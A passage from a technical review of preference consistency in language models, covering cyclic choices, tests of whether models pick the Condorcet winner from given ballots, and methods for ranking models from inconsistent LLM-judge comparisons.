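The researchers call the apparent agreement an artifact of averaging and say that the average rankings match none of the models' individual sets. But in their detailed results, GPT-5.2's average ranking matches the one it gave in the fourth block in both presentation orders.

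The researchers averaged over both presentation orders and blocks at once, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement is an artifact. Averaging over the two orders removes position bias, which is often desirable, but averaging over blocks combines judgments about different situations. Averaging only the two orders within each block would show how much of the inconsistency came from position.

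The agreement on physical care and loyalty may have arisen because the models were responding to how serious the situations were rather than to the principles involved. In every block, people had rated the physical-care violation as more serious than the loyalty violation.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Chawla and colleagues favour mixtures of orders, while Wasson and colleagues rejected them in 47 of 60 sets. The two papers seem to conflict partly because both report failures of "random utility" but define the term differently. Chawla and colleagues use it for fixed scores with independent, identically distributed noise, while Wasson and colleagues use it for any mixture of orders, including the kind that Chawla and colleagues propose.

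Pooling probably explains much of the remaining difference. Chawla and colleagues repeated their noise test within each wording and order, but they fitted the mixture to answers pooled across all eight conditions. If a model ranks items differently under two wordings, the pooled answers will look like a mixture of two orders, even though a user who keeps to one wording would see only one of those orders. Wasson and colleagues found few mixtures in separate sets and many after averaging, as we would expect if pooling were the cause. Fitting the mixture within each condition would test this, as would checking whether the fitted orders correspond to particular wordings.

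The two studies also use different standards. A mixture can predict choices better than one noisy ranking and still fail an exact test. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A 70% of the time each. These probabilities sum to 2.1, which is above the maximum of 2 for any mixture of orders, so no mixture fits exactly. But an equal mixture of three orders misses each probability by only about 3 percentage points, while the best Bradley-Terry fit misses each by 20. Chawla and colleagues' method would favour the mixture here, although Wasson and colleagues' method would reject it.

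The exact test can also reject choices that are almost perfectly consistent. If a model picks A over B and B over C 99.9% of the time, a mixture of rankings requires it to pick A over C at least 99.8% of the time, so 99% would fail. In Wasson and colleagues' results, some sets failed the mixture test even though the choices followed one ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair. Their description of the test omits the numerical tolerance. Reporting the distance to the nearest mixture would be more informative than a pass or fail.

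Tests on sampled answers are less likely to reject a mixture, because sampling error can account for small departures from one. That may be one reason why Song and colleagues, from the same laboratory, rarely rejected mixtures in their Llama tests and usually found that a mixture was the best description. They also used five options instead of seven and combined the two presentation orders. When the orders are combined, position bias produces even splits, which fit a mixture well but don't support any particular ranking, so position bias alone could have made mixtures look like the better account.

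The studies also differ in their models and items. Chawla and colleagues tested downloadable models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on sets of 50 items, and no model appears in both studies. On the Moral Machine alone, their models' effective numbers range from 1.00 to 4.89, so the choice of models could easily change the conclusion. Without a shared model and task, nobody can tell how much these differences contribute.

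The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. One noisy ranking is too simple to describe many of these models' choices, but neither study shows that the models switch between coherent sets of values. Running both analyses on the same answers, one wording and presentation order at a time, would be a fairer comparison. Others could start with the choice probabilities that Wasson and colleagues have published.

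### Models that reason before answering

The results for first tokens may not hold for models that reason before they answer. Wasson and colleagues had to turn reasoning off because their method can't measure choice probabilities after a model has reasoned, and they leave open whether reasoning would make choices more transitive.

Chawla and colleagues recorded reasoning models' final answers but didn't test the same model with and without reasoning. The closest comparison in their study is between DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, and Qwen 2.5 14B, a non-reasoning model built on the same base model. DeepSeek-R1's excess over a single noisy order was smaller than Qwen's on populations, jokes (2.4 percentage points against 3.8) and half-lives (2.1 against 5.5), but twice as large on the moral dilemmas. The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so reasoning may not explain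 these differences.

Other studies suggest that reasoning reduces inconsistency without removing it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment by Tak and colleagues in which models that used extra reasoning tokens complied substantially better with a set of four axioms that included transitivity. But *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* reports that even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, were not fully consistent on tasks as simple as comparing points on a line.

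Reasoning could also introduce cycles. A model that lists each option's advantages and picks the option with more of them is following the rule from the accuracy, clarity and brevity example. If its written reasoning names the criteria, a tester can ask the model to score each option on each criterion separately, use the rule to work out which cycles to expect from those scores, and check whether those cycles appear in new pairwise judgments.

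## Testing whether a model picks the Condorcet winner of given ballots

When a language model decides for a group whose ballots are in the prompt, a tester can work out from the ballots which option wins under each voting rule, in addition to comparing the model's answers with one another. Only that comparison is possible when the model judges by its own standards.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often current models pick the Condorcet winner from ballots given in the prompt, though such a test is easy to build. Several studies of related questions provide indirect evidence.

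### Ballots on which the rules disagree

Randomly generated ballots make a poor test, because the common voting rules usually agree on them. Burka, Puppe and colleagues, in *And the winner is ... Chevalier de Borda*, trained small neural networks to pick the Borda winner from seven voters' rankings of three options. On new random ballots, the networks picked a Borda winner 99.5% of the time, but they also picked an option with the highest Copeland score 92.6% of the time. A Condorcet winner always has the highest Copeland score, so a model that followed Borda could look almost Condorcet-consistent on random ballots.

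The tester needs ballots on which the rules elect different options. Five rules are worth separating from the Condorcet winner:

- Plurality elects the option with the most first places.
- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, moves each of its ballots to the next option on that ballot, and repeats until one option is left.
- The Borda count, with three options, gives two points for a first place and one for a second.
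- The highest-minimum rule elects the option whose lowest rating is highest. With rankings, it elects the option whose worst position on any ballot is best.
- The summed-ratings rule elects the option with the largest total rating. It needs ratings, so it gives no answer when the ballots contain only rankings.

The four profiles below distinguish between the voting rules that use rankings. "3 ABC" means three voters rank A first, B second and C third.

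| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 | Profile 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 3 ABC, 2 BCA | 4 ABC, 3 CBA, 2 BCA | 4 ABC, 1 BCA | 4 ABC, 3 CAB, 2 BCA |
| A against B | 3–2 | 4–5 | 4–1 | 7–2 |
| A against C | 3–2 | 4–5 | 4–1 | 4–5 |
| B against C | 5–0 | 6–3 | 5–0 | 6–3 |
| **Condorcet winner** | A | B | A | None |
| First places for A, B, C | 3, 2, 0 | 4, 2, 3 | 4, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Plurality winner | A | A | A | A |
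| Instant-runoff winner | A | C | A | C |
| Borda points for A, B, C | 6, 7, 2 | 8, 11, 8 | 8, 6, 1 | 11, 8, 8 |
| Borda winner | B | B | A | A |
| Highest-minimum winner | B | B | B | Tie |

Profile 1 is a five-ballot version of the electorate that Barbaro and Kurella describe, in which the majority's favourite loses under the Borda count. In Profile 2, the Condorcet winner, B, has the fewest first places, so instant runoff eliminates it first. B's two ballots then go to C, which beats A by 5 to 4.

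Profile 3 changes one ballot of Profile 1 from BCA to ABC. This makes A the Borda winner, but B is still the only option that nobody ranks last. A model that picks B in Profile 1 and A in Profile 3 could be following Borda, while one that picks B in both could be following the highest-minimum rule.

Profile 4 is the control. It has the same first-place votes and instant-runoff winner as Profile 2, but its majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner for a model to miss.

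A model could pick the Condorcet winner in Profiles 1, 2 and 3 without comparing majorities. It could give each candidate one point for a first place, w points for a second place and none for a last place, with w between 2/7 and 1/3. Adding a profile with 5 ABC and 4 BCA ballots would detect this, because A is the Condorcet winner by 5 to 4 but B wins on points whenever w is above 1/5.

### What to ask

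For each profile, the tester asks four kinds of question, each in a new conversation:

1. Ask for one overall winner without naming a rule, for example "Which option should the group choose?"
2. Ask about each pair separately: how many voters rank A above B, and which of the two does the group prefer?
3. Name a rule, describe it, and ask the model to apply it.
4. Repeat each question word for word, then change one feature of it at a time.

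The question "Which option would beat each of the others in a one-on-one vote?" describes the Condorcet winner, so it belongs with the questions that name a voting rule, not with the overall question. If a model answers it correctly but picks a different option when asked to choose for the group, the model can find the Condorcet winner but used another standard to make that choice.

Asking the model for both a vote count and a preference in each pair separates its counting from its judgment. In Profile 1, a model might correctly report that three of the five voters rank A above B and still say that the group prefers B, because B has more Borda points.

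Another useful test is to delete C from the ballots and ask the model to choose between A and B. Three voters then prefer A and two prefer B, so plurality, instant runoff and Borda all elect A. If the model switches from B to A when C is removed, C affected its choice between the other two. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that methods for training models on people's preferences should avoid this whenever possible. A method that avoids it satisfies what voting theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

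Questions that name a rule must also say how to break ties. In Profile 4, each option beats one other, so all three have a Copeland score of one and the winner depends on the tie-break. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that a tester could copy. Each election has a fixed priority order, and the option highest in that order wins a tie. If options tie for elimination in instant runoff, the lowest one is eliminated. The paper's benchmark instead tests whether a model that casts one ballot can gain by misreporting its preferences, and the paper contains no results for language models. Its practice of counting unreadable answers separately is also useful here, since an answer such as "A or B" isn't a vote for either.

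Profile 4 needs an extra question that asks for the Condorcet winner. The correct answer is that there is none. A model that names a winner may be guessing on the other profiles too.

The changes in the last step should include the names of the options and the order of the ballots. If the tester always uses the profiles as printed, a model that always picks "A" will be right in Profiles 1 and 3, and so will a model that copies the first choice on the first ballot. Assigning the three names to the options in all six possible ways and shuffling the ballots exposes both shortcuts.

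Shuffling the ballots matters even when a system seems to have learned the voting rule. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025) trained three types of neural network to imitate plurality, Borda and Copeland. The networks usually produced the correct winner, but they often broke anonymity, the requirement that the result stay the same when voters swap places. Language models may behave differently from these small networks built for voting, but the check is easy to run.

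### How the answers separate the causes

| Cause | Overall winner | Vote counts in each pair | Named rules | Repeating and rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounting | Often wrong when majorities are narrow | Wrong | Wrong | Errors increase with the number of ballots |
| Another rule | That rule's winner in every profile | Right | Right | Little change |
| Noise | Varies | Mostly right | Mostly right | Repeating changes answers as often as rewording |
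| Presentation | Depends on names, order or setting | May vary with the layout | May vary with the layout | Rewording changes answers more often than repeating |
| Stable cyclic behaviour | May be right | Right | Right | The same cycle returns |

A model can have more than one of these problems, and some of them look alike until the tester compares several profiles.

A model that miscounts can give the same answer as one that uses another rule. B beats A by a single vote in Profile 2, so a model that misreads one ballot may count A as the winner of that pair. If it then picks A, its answer matches the plurality winner. The model's vote counts distinguish the two cases, because a model that follows plurality can still correctly report that five voters rank B above A.

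Giving the model the correct pairwise totals removes the need to count, but it also suggests that pairwise majorities are what matters. If the model's choice improves, it may have miscounted before, or it may have started using pairwise majorities only because the totals suggested them.

Random mistakes can look like alternation between voting rules. Suppose a model answers Profile 1 with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If it is alternating between pairwise majorities and Borda, it should always pick B in Profile 2 and A in Profile 3, because the two rules agree there. If it is making random mistakes, some should also appear in those profiles, and it should occasionally pick C in Profile 1, which no reasonable rule elects because every voter prefers B to C.

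A model's pairwise preferences can contain a stable cycle without affecting the overall winner. Suppose a model prefers the option with more first places when the lead is at least two, and otherwise follows the majority. In Profile 2, it prefers A to B because A has four first places and B has two. The other pairs have closer first-place counts, so it follows the majority and prefers B to C and C to A. The model's preferences will form this cycle every time it applies the rule to these ballots, even though the ballots themselves contain no cycle.

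The same three answers would be correct for Profile 4, so a tester needs both profiles to tell whether a model's answers depend on the ballots or form this cycle regardless.

### Current models choosing for two people

Du ran the closest test to this procedure on recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each chose one of five options for two users who had rated all five. One experiment used 1,000 sets of random whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, and the other used 1,000 sets of real film ratings from MovieLens, a public collection.

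In 600 of the profiles in each experiment, the option with the highest total rating differed from the option with the highest minimum rating. Du presented every profile with three different instructions. Du asked only for a recommendation in one, told the model in another to choose a reasonable way to combine the ratings and explain it briefly, and said in the third that the users wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences.

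To check whether the models could apply the two rules, Du named each rule in turn on 250 of the random profiles where the rules disagreed. The models chose the correct option in all 1,500 trials. Miscounting is therefore unlikely to explain their choices when Du named no rule, at least with only ten ratings to read.

When the models weren't told which rule to use, they disagreed. The table shows how often each one chose the option with the highest total on the 600 profiles where the rules conflict. When they didn't choose that option, they nearly always chose the one with the highest minimum.

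| Ratings and instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, recommendation only | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Random, model chooses the method | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Films, recommendation only | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Films, model chooses the method | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

The top row is only weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol adds up ratings and that Claude Sonnet 5 more often protects the less satisfied person. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the highest total far less often for films than in the top row, and all three models' shares changed when the instruction asked them to choose a method. That instruction also asked for an explanation, so it's unclear which part of it caused the change.

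When asked only for a recommendation, the models usually gave one without raising the question of how to combine the ratings. They recommended a single option in 93.3% to 97.9% of these conflicting cases. When users kept the choice of method for themselves, the models recommended an option in only one of 3,600 responses. In almost all the others, they explained which option each method would favour and asked users which method they wanted.

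The table below shows how often a model's choice changed when the random ratings stayed the same. It adds Qwen 3.6 Plus and a travel setting to the earlier comparison between repeating Du's prompt and changing its setting.

| Second prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 8.0% | 20.4% | 10.0% |
| Restaurant setting | 15.2% | 20.0% | 17.6% |
| Travel setting | 14.8% | 24.0% | 14.4% |

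Like GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.6 Plus changed its choices more often in both new settings than on an identical repeat. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate was higher only in the travel setting, and only slightly.

None of these choices passed over a Condorcet winner. With two voters, an option beats another only if at least one voter prefers it and neither prefers the other option. A Condorcet winner must therefore be a first choice of both voters. Such an option would also have the highest total and the highest minimum, so the two rules couldn't conflict over it.

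Each of Du's experiments included 200 profiles with a shared first choice. These profiles have a Condorcet winner, but they can't show whether a model follows majorities, because almost any sensible rule elects the same option. A version with three users would be much more informative. For example, if two users rate A 6 and B 5 while the third rates A 0 and B 10, A wins by 2 to 1, but B has the higher total and the higher minimum.

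### Knowing the rules

Recent models can correctly answer some questions about the relevant theory. In *Social Choice Quiz Results*, Peters (2026) gave ten models 25 multiple-choice questions in a single prompt. One model took the quiz twice, which made 11 sets of answers. None of them included the wrong answer that the Borda count always elects the Condorcet winner. Scores ranged from 5 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 20 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

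Another question asked for the smallest number of voters that can leave four options without a Condorcet winner. The answer is two, because two voters with different first choices are enough. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Mistral model got it right. The quiz tests knowledge of voting theory, which a model may not use when someone asks it to pick a restaurant.

### Larger groups

Du's perfect result for named rules may not extend to larger groups. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) tested four small models on 1,000 groups with two, four or eight members and 5 to 50 options. The prompt described one of four rules: highest total, highest minimum, highest single rating, or most ratings above a threshold.

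Phi-4, the largest model at 14 billion parameters, was almost always correct with up to 80 ratings. All four models did worse with 100 or more ratings. Across all groups, accuracy was 83% for Phi-4, 73% for Mistral 7B, and 56% for both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. An answer counted as correct if it contained any of the tied winners. This lenient scoring probably helped Mistral, which listed more options than the rules produced.

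Some rules were harder than others. Across the models, accuracy was 82% for the highest single rating, 62% for the highest total and 58% for the highest minimum, so a tester who names only one rule might misjudge how well a model can count.

With 200 ratings, Phi-4 was correct 53% of the time when the prompt listed the ratings by option and 24% of the time when it listed them by person. Listing by option puts all the numbers for a total next to each other, but a pairwise count compares two options on the same ballot, so the best layout for totals may not be the best for finding a Condorcet winner. Adding three worked examples raised Phi-4's accuracy on groups with 50 options from 57% to 85%.

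These models are small and now old, and current ones can probably handle more ratings. The results are still a reason to increase the number of ballots gradually. If a model picks the Condorcet winner with five voters but not with fifty, the tester should check whether the model counted the votes correctly before concluding that it switched to a different voting rule.

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile also tested models without naming a rule to follow. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025), they had four small models recommend ten items to groups of four people, who had rated 25, 50 or 75 items from 0 to 100. They compared each list with the lists that the four rules would produce, using a score that gives more credit for matches near the top.

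The lists from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi-4 generally came closest to summed ratings, while Gemma 3 12B's were closer to the highest single rating. The differences were often small. With 25 items, for example, Llama's lists scored 0.92 against summed ratings and 0.88 against the highest single rating, while random lists scored 0.67 against summed ratings. The comparison also didn't include a Condorcet-consistent rule. Options with high totals tend to win pairwise majorities, so these results can't show whether a model was following totals or majorities.

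A model's explanations don't establish which rule it used either. With 25 items, 21% of Llama's explanations described averaging ratings and 76% cited popularity without defining it. With 75 items, 74% described averaging and 23% cited undefined popularity. But at both sizes, its lists were closest to those produced by summing ratings. A tester should therefore infer the rule from the model's choices and check the explanation against them.

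### A model with a full preference profile

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), Chooi, Gölz and colleagues gave a GPT model a test very close to the one described here. The model received 20 political statements and the complete rankings of 20 simulated voters, and had to select one statement. They ran the test about 40 times for each of six topics.

They scored the selections using the proportional veto core, a standard that protects minorities, rather than by whether each was a Condorcet winner. Under this standard, a group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set contains more than 70% of all the alternatives. In general, the group's share of the voters and the set's share of the alternatives must add up to more than 100%.

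This standard can reject a Condorcet winner. In Profile 1, the two BCA voters are 40% of the group, and both prefer B and C, which are 67% of the options, to A. These shares add up to 107%, which is over 100%, so the two voters can block A. Nobody can block B, because the three voters who prefer A to B are 60% of the group and A is only 33% of the options, for a total of 93%. A model that picked A, the Condorcet winner, would therefore fail this standard.

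For each selected statement, Chooi and colleagues measured how much they would have to relax the standard before no group of voters could block the statement. Zero is the best score. The table compares the average scores, in percentage points, of GPT and the Schulze method, a Condorcet-consistent rule.

| Topic | GPT, statements only | GPT, statements and rankings | Schulze method |
|---|---|---|---|
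| Abortion | 0.38 | 1.43 | 1.08 |
| Electoral College | 0.48 | 3.65 | 0.40 |
| Healthcare | 0.48 | 1.63 | 0.30 |
| Policing | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Environment | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Trust in institutions | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Giving GPT the rankings made its selections worse on the three most polarizing topics and better on the other three. The worse results are surprising because the rankings contain the information needed to avoid statements that many voters dislike. One possible explanation is that the model had trouble reading 400 positions.

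The last two columns differ, so GPT didn't always select the Schulze winner. This doesn't prove that it passed over a Condorcet winner, because it might have chosen a different option only where the majorities formed a cycle. Chooi and colleagues have published their code, so someone could repeat the selections and count how often GPT picked the Condorcet winner.

The model did better on some topics when it could write a new statement from the same information. Its average fell to 0.30 on abortion and 0.25 on policing, both below Schulze's. But the new statement is not on the original ballots, so testing whether it is the Condorcet winner would require new rankings from every voter.

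### Neural networks trained on Condorcet winners

Before language models, researchers studied what rule a neural network would learn from examples of election results. Burka and colleagues trained small networks only on sets of ballots that had a Condorcet winner, each labeled with that winner. They then tested the networks on new random ballots with three to five options and 7, 9 or 11 voters.

In eight of the nine combinations of options and voters, the networks agreed with the Borda count more often than with Copeland, even though their training examples were Condorcet winners. With five options and seven voters, they picked a Borda winner 97.2% of the time and a Copeland winner 88.7% of the time. Only with three options and seven voters did they pick a Copeland winner more often, by 0.2 percentage points.

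Part of the reason may be that Borda is easier to calculate from the networks' input. Each ballot was a list of pairwise comparisons, and adding up an option's wins across the ballots gives its Borda points. To find the Condorcet winner, a network must work out which option won each pair and then check whether one option won all its pairs. The new random ballots could also include cases without a Condorcet winner, for which the training gave no guidance.

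The preference for Borda may also depend on the amount of training. According to Hornischer and Terzopoulou, networks trained on Condorcet winners moved from Borda towards Copeland as they saw more examples. When they themselves tried to teach networks a voting principle by adding examples of it, the networks did not follow the principle more often.

This history is a reason to include Borda among the rules to test, but it is weak evidence about language models, which learn about voting mainly from text and can carry out a count step by step.

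### When passing over the Condorcet winner is reasonable

Majority counts ignore how strongly voters prefer one option to another. If the voters in Profile 1 rated the options from 0 to 10, two different sets of ratings could give the same rankings and therefore the same majority counts.

| | Three ABC voters | Two BCA voters | Totals for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | A 6, B 5, C 1 | B 10, C 4, A 0 | 18, 35, 11 |
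| Strong majority | A 10, B 3, C 0 | B 6, C 5, A 2 | 34, 21, 10 |

When the majority prefers A only mildly, choosing A instead of B gives three people one more point each and two people ten fewer points each. Many people would consider B the better choice, although A is the Condorcet winner. When the majority prefers A strongly, A also has the higher total.

These ratings can also help show which rule a model follows. A model that adds up ratings should pick B for the mild majority and A for the strong one. A model that follows majorities should pick A both times. One that follows Borda or the highest-minimum rule should pick B both times, because B has more Borda points and the higher minimum in each case.

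The argument from strength of preference is weaker when the ballots contain only rankings, because the Borda count treats every step in a ranking as equally important, which may be wrong. Even with the strong majority above, it elects B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda can give too little weight to an intense majority preference and that adding similar options can change its winner.

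People may use the same rating scale differently. If one person gives every disliked option a 0 and another never goes below 4, adding up their ratings gives the first person more influence. Du's calculations treat the two users' ratings as comparable, which is easier to justify for the artificial ratings than for the film ratings.

Researchers disagree about which standard a model should meet. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that a model should return the answer that a majority prefers. Chooi and colleagues argue that a method for finding common ground should not let a slight majority override everyone else, and they criticize the Schulze method for allowing this. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) notes that even voting theorists have not agreed on a best rule.

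Developers also use a rule that isn't Condorcet-consistent when they train models on human feedback. A common method fits a Bradley-Terry model to people's comparisons of responses and rewards the language model for responses with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that, when people disagree and there is enough data, these scores rank the responses by Borda count. Borda tends to favour a compromise over a response that a narrow majority likes best. A model trained this way won't necessarily apply Borda to ballots in a prompt, because the training combines people's preferences and doesn't teach the model to count votes.

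What counts as an error should therefore depend on the task. If a user asks for the option that would beat every other option in a majority vote, any answer except the Condorcet winner is wrong, whatever the ratings are. If the user asks for the best choice for the group, B is a defensible answer to the mild-majority case, and the tester should record which rule the answer fits instead of marking it wrong.

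### Another rule or no stable rule

That defence works only if the model follows a rule. If the model picks B in one run because B protects the minority, then picks A in another run on the same ballots, the same principle can't justify both answers.

The most direct check is to predict the model's answers to new profiles. After finding a rule that fits the first set of answers, the tester writes the new profiles, calculates the rule's winner in each, and only then asks the model. This order guards against choosing a rule to fit the new answers, which is easy with only a few profiles.

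Du's repeated trials show that a model can choose consistently even when its overall shares look random. On random ratings, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the highest total 43.9% of the time. If it had picked randomly between the two rules at that rate, its choice would have changed on about 49% of identical repeats, but it changed on only 20.4%. For Qwen 3.6 Plus, the corresponding figures are about 48% and 10.0%. Both models were therefore responding fairly consistently to something in the ratings, although neither rule describes their choices.

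GPT-5.6 Sol's results, by contrast, are consistent with a model that adds up ratings and occasionally departs from that rule by chance. It chose the option with the highest total 95.5% of the time on random ratings. If the exceptions were random, about 8.6% of its choices would change on a repeat, close to the actual 8.0%. These comparisons are approximate because Du ran the repeats on 250 profiles with a separate prompt, and the shares may have differed there.

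Even GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent rule did not hold for films, where it chose the option with the highest total only 55.6% of the time. Du concludes that such shares describe behaviour under particular conditions and not a stable policy. But a fixed rule could produce different shares when the ratings differ. For example, a model might choose the option with the highest total unless it leaves someone with a very low rating. The model's share would then depend on how often such low ratings occurred.

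To distinguish these explanations, a tester could estimate the cutoff for a "very low" rating from half of the profiles and use it to predict the choices in the other half. If the same cutoff, adjusted for the rating scale, works for random ratings, films and restaurants, the model has a consistent rule that differs from majority voting. If each setting needs a new cutoff, the setting is affecting the choice. If no cutoff predicts the choices better than the overall share, the tester should try other rules before concluding that the model has none.

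## Choosing a winner or a ranking when the judgments are inconsistent

A team that has to choose one of several drafts to publish, or rank twenty models, may have to decide using judgments that contain cycles. The result then depends on which comparisons the team makes and how it combines them.

### Comparison order and fixed baselines

When three options form a cycle, the last one to enter a knockout always wins. An option that beats all the others wins a knockout in any order, so only the knockout's winner needs to be checked against the rest. With fifty options, the knockout takes 49 comparisons, and checking the winner against the options it hasn't met takes at most 48 more. Comparing every pair would take 1,225. If the winner loses any of the extra comparisons, no option beats all the others, and a different order could have produced a different winner.

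Sorting algorithms carry a similar risk. They save comparisons by assuming transitivity, so once A has beaten B and B has beaten C, they don't compare A with C.

When every option is compared with one fixed baseline, the choice of baseline can also decide the result. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, using A as the baseline gives the ranking C, A, B. Using B gives A, B, C, and using C gives B, C, A, so each option comes first under one of the three baselines.

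AlpacaEval ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one baseline model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* measures how much the ranking depends on the baseline. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, which produced 20 rankings. Only four models held the same place in all of them. On average, any two rankings had 61% of the models in the same place.

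The win rates over all the instructions contained no cycles, so cycles among the models didn't cause these changes. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under a Bradley-Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. So the two OpenAI models tie head to head, but GPT-4-Turbo leads by four points when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline. Sampling error may explain some of the changes in rank, since models this close can swap places by chance.

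Xu and colleagues recommend a round robin, in which the judge compares every pair of models, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit to the results. They checked the rankings against Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. The last column below is calculated from the Kendall correlation, which depends on how many of the 190 pairs of models the two rankings order differently.

| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs in opposite order |
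|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| One baseline, corrected for length | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin, corrected for length | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

The round robin reduced the number of disagreements by four or five, while correcting for the judge's preference for long answers reduced it by 17 or 18. A preference for length produces no cycles, so a team that looked only for cycles would have missed the larger source of disagreement.

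In a round robin, a model joining a leaderboard of 20 needs 19 sets of comparisons. Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament called SWIM, which needs about five and matches the new model against opponents close to its current estimated strength. SWIM's rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as the round robin's did.

### Four ways to read a full set of comparisons

Different methods can produce different winners even when every pair has been compared. In the first example below, A beats both rivals, while in the second the three options form a cycle.

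| | A beats both | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 60% |
| B over C | 100% | 90% |
| C over A | 40% | 70% |
| Average win rates of A, B, C | 60%, 70%, 20% | 45%, 65%, 40% |
| Copeland scores of A, B, C | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Kemeny ranking | A, B, C | B, C, A |
| Bradley-Terry ranking | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Maximal lottery over A, B, C | 100%, 0%, 0% | 57%, 29%, 14% |

Copeland scores ignore the size of each win, so they often leave ties, as in the cycle here.

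The Kemeny ranking contradicts as few judgments as possible. If the judge compares each pair 100 times, the ranking B, C, A contradicts 100 of the answers in the second example: 60 for A over B, 30 for A over C and 10 for C over B. The next best ranking, A, B, C, contradicts 120. An option that beats all the others always comes first in a Kemeny ranking. Kemeny rankings are hard to compute when there are many options. Ten options have 3.6 million possible rankings, and larger sets usually require an approximation.

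*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses the same idea to measure inconsistency. Its score is the smallest number of judgments that would have to change for a judge's answers to form a ranking, with ties allowed. In the earlier five-option example, one unusual answer created three cyclic triads, but this score would be 1.

A Bradley-Terry fit can miss an option that beats all the others. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the fitted scores must reproduce each option's total wins, so the fit ranks options by average win rate. In the first example, which has the same majorities as Profile 1, B's perfect record against C outweighs its loss to A. The fitted scores imply that A beats B only 42% of the time, although the judge picked A 60% of the time. The fit is reasonable for estimating overall strength, but a tester who wants the option that beats all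 the others should check the pairs directly.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* shows how this can affect training. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons of three colours with the same majorities. After standard training, which uses a Bradley-Terry reward model, the model almost always named the colour with the highest average win rate rather than the Condorcet winner. When the researchers removed the least popular colour from the comparisons, the model trained the same way favoured the Condorcet winner.

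The paper recommends a maximal lottery, which picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no option would beat the lottery's pick by majority on average. If one option beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100%. In a three-option cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins in the second example are 80 points between B and C, 40 between C and A, and 20 between A and B, so A gets 80/140, or 57%.

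The lottery gives A the highest probability even though the Kemeny ranking puts A last. B beats C by four times the margin by which A beats B, so the lottery must be four times as likely to pick A as C to avoid losing to B. When the colour preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, the model trained with a lottery-like method named each colour about a third of the time, while standard training settled on one arbitrary colour. A lottery avoids arbitrarily making one option the permanent winner, but it gives different answers to the same question and doesn't produce a ranking.

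### Removing cycles from the judgments

Several methods change the judgments themselves, or the model that makes them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, combine several judges. The published version, *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2026), calls the method PGED. It has four steps:

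1. Each judge compares every pair of options, and each preference becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser.
2. The method adds up the judges' arrows, so that an arrow's weight reflects how strongly the judges favour one option over the other.
3. It deletes the set of arrows with the smallest total weight that breaks every cycle, using an approximation to find it.
4. It ranks each option by how many others can be reached from it by following the remaining arrows.

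In the cycle above, the third step deletes A over B, the narrowest win, and leaves the Kemeny ranking B, C, A.

Hu and colleagues had Qwen2-72B write ten answers to each question from five benchmarks, then used three small models as judges to choose the best one. The answers chosen by a single judge scored 52.0 to 52.7 on average. Combining all of the three judges' pairwise judgments raised the score to 54.9, and deleting the conflicting judgments raised it to 56.1, so most of the gain came from using several judges.

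A second test compared a ranking of 30 models with AlpacaEval's ranking. Deleting conflicting arrows raised the average correlation from 70.7% to 72.5%. The choice of rule for merging rankings from different questions mattered more, with correlations ranging from 66.6% to 77.2% depending on the rule.

They also prove that the method recovers the true order with high probability if each judge's errors are independent and affect fewer than half of the pairs. But with ten options and judges that reverse 20% of pairs, their formula guarantees a 95% chance of success only with 167 judges. The method may work with far fewer, but the proof doesn't explain its success with three judges. The proof also assumes that a true order exists.

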